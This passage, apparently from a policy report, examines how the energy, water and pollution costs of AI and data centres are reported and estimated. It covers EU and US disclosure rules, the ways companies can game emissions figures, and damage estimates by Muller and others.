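The European Union collects the most systematic data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, renewable energy use and waste heat use every year. It classifies sites by whose servers they house rather than by what the servers do, so the data do not show how much of the energy goes to AI. It also requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential and publish only totals.

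Those totals are far from complete. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they show data centres using 20.7 TWh in 2025, while the IEA's estimate for Europe is 72 TWh. Differences in the countries and sites covered may explain part of the gap, but Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that only about a third of operators had submitted complete data. The totals also show electricity use rising by 26% and water use by 52%, but some of that growth could be due to better reporting.

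Operators are free to publish their own figures, but few do. By late 2025, 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026). For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists filed freedom-of-information requests for the full data in all 27 EU member states. Lighthouse Reports has since complained under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. The convention's complaints committee was due to rule in November on whether to admit the complaint.

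In September 2026 the Commission presented a public label that will grade each data centre from A to G. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which makes the first labels due by 15 August 2027. A site gets an A for energy if its PUE is 1.15 or lower, and a G for water if it uses more than 1 litre per kWh of computing. A data centre that matched Google's worldwide averages would get an A for energy and a G for water.

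These grades measure ratios, so a small site and one a hundred times larger can have the same label. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that such ratios "conceal more than they reveal". The ratios also give little information about how efficiently the computers use electricity. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the spring draft for this omission. A building can have an excellent PUE even if its servers waste half their electricity on idle time.

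#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt. The public has no right to see the documentation, so outside researchers cannot yet use it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the main obligations for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Commission has also consulted on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI models. In *EU targets AI energy consumption transparency*, Nemko expects this consultation to help prepare an energy label. A common method would matter more than the label, because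 without one developers could report figures that cover quite different things.

#### The United States

In late October 2026, the United States had no single federal reporting law for data centres, only a mixture of bills and proposed rules, according to *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026). A new law in New Jersey requires operators to report to the state's utility regulator twice a year (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). The reports must cover total energy use, the energy used for cooling and for computing equipment, backup power, water sources and peak daily water use.

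The peak figure is especially useful for planning local water systems. But these items describe a whole site, and none would show how much of the site's computing is for AI.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor that knew a model's electricity use per token could estimate what the model costs to run and how low its price could go. Competitors could also judge how well the product is selling from the number of tokens served. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that confidentiality and commercial sensitivity have already caused difficulties under the EU's reporting rules.

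This argument is much weaker for a site's annual electricity and water use, because those totals combine many customers and products. Secrecy may not serve the companies well either. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that outside estimates have often been several times too high, so a provider that published good figures could lower the emissions its customers report. If a figure is sensitive, a regulator or auditor could check it privately and publish a total.

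Gaming the figures is harder to prevent. Suppose a company uses 10 TWh of electricity a year, half of it for AI, and has bought 5 TWh of clean power. If it assigned all the clean power to AI, it could report zero market-based emissions for its AI products without buying more. Under the white paper's proposal, companies would have to divide clean power among products in proportion to their electricity use and disclose how they did so. Developers could also lower their average per query by counting millions of tiny background requests as queries.

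Audits would catch some of this, but the EU's draft label rules leave partial auditing of the reported data to a review due by the end of 2028.

### Attempts at a total

The broadest monetary estimates so far cover pollution or climate damage. Muller estimated the emissions from the power used by about 2,800 American data centres in 2025, based on the average for each regional grid, and put a dollar value on the damage. The total is $24.6 billion a year, about 80% of it from greenhouse gases. That is nearly 10 cents per kWh, compared with an average commercial electricity price of about 13 cents. Changing one major assumption at a time gives a range of $10 billion to $33 billion.

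Muller attributes only $3.7 billion of this to AI, assuming that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity. AI's portion would be $7.4 billion at the 30% share that the IEA's figures imply for AI-focused sites worldwide. Muller writes that a precise share remains "out of reach".

Muller also compares the $3.7 billion in pollution damage from AI's electricity use with possible economic gains. If AI raised American GDP by 0.1%, the damage would equal about 12% of the gain, and if it raised GDP by 0.5%, about 2.4%. This is a reasonable check on scale, and it suggests that pollution from electricity alone is unlikely to outweigh a noticeable rise in output. But the GDP gains are assumed, and the comparison leaves out effects on jobs, learning, wellbeing and water.

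State comparisons are less informative because much of the value that a data centre in North Dakota helps to create could appear in another state's accounts. In North Dakota, the damage from data centres is more than five times the GDP of the state's data-processing industry, while California has 37% of that industry's national GDP and 2% of the damage.

Ye and colleagues consider a much longer period. They find that with weak climate policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI resembles earlier information technology, and a quarter if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. With an optimal carbon tax, the losses shrink to 3.6% and 1.1% of the gains, respectively.

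These results depend on assumed growth up to 2100, and they cover all AI, not just generative AI. They also include emissions that most people would not call a cost of computing. In the modest scenario, AI's computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100, while the larger economy that AI makes possible adds 12.8 billion. Any other invention that made people richer would also raise emissions by enlarging the economy. The finding about policy seems more useful than the exact fractions, since the loss depends far more on whether governments price carbon than on which kind of growth AI brings.

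Some published totals cover more than their labels suggest. Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI* gives a health cost approaching $20 billion a year by 2030, but the figure comes from an early version of the study by Han and colleagues, which covers all data centres.

### What a defensible partial account would contain

An honest account for one country and one year would add only costs that have the same scope and a reasonably accepted price, and list the others in their own units.

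| Item | Unit | Include in the money total? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate damage from electricity | Dollars, at several carbon prices | Yes |
| Air pollution | Dollars, with deaths also shown | Yes |
| Hardware manufacture | Tonnes and dollars | Yes, if suppliers' reports do not overlap |
| Water | Litres, by place and season | No, because the harm depends on local scarcity |
| Power bills | Dollars, by who pays and who receives | Only the part that is not a transfer |
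| Employment | Jobs and months out of work | Not until studies isolate AI's effect |
| Skill and loneliness | Test scores and survey scales | No |
| Severe psychological harm | Verified cases | Not until researchers can estimate the excess |
| Benefits to others | Dollars or the original units | On a separate line |

For the United States in 2025, analysts can so far estimate only the costs of climate damage and air pollution from electricity. Muller's lowest damage estimate with a 15% share for AI gives about $1.5 billion, and the highest with a 30% share gives about $10 billion. Other assumptions could give totals outside that range. AI's net external cost could also be below $1.5 billion, because these totals leave out external benefits, such as published discoveries. They also leave out the remaining harms.
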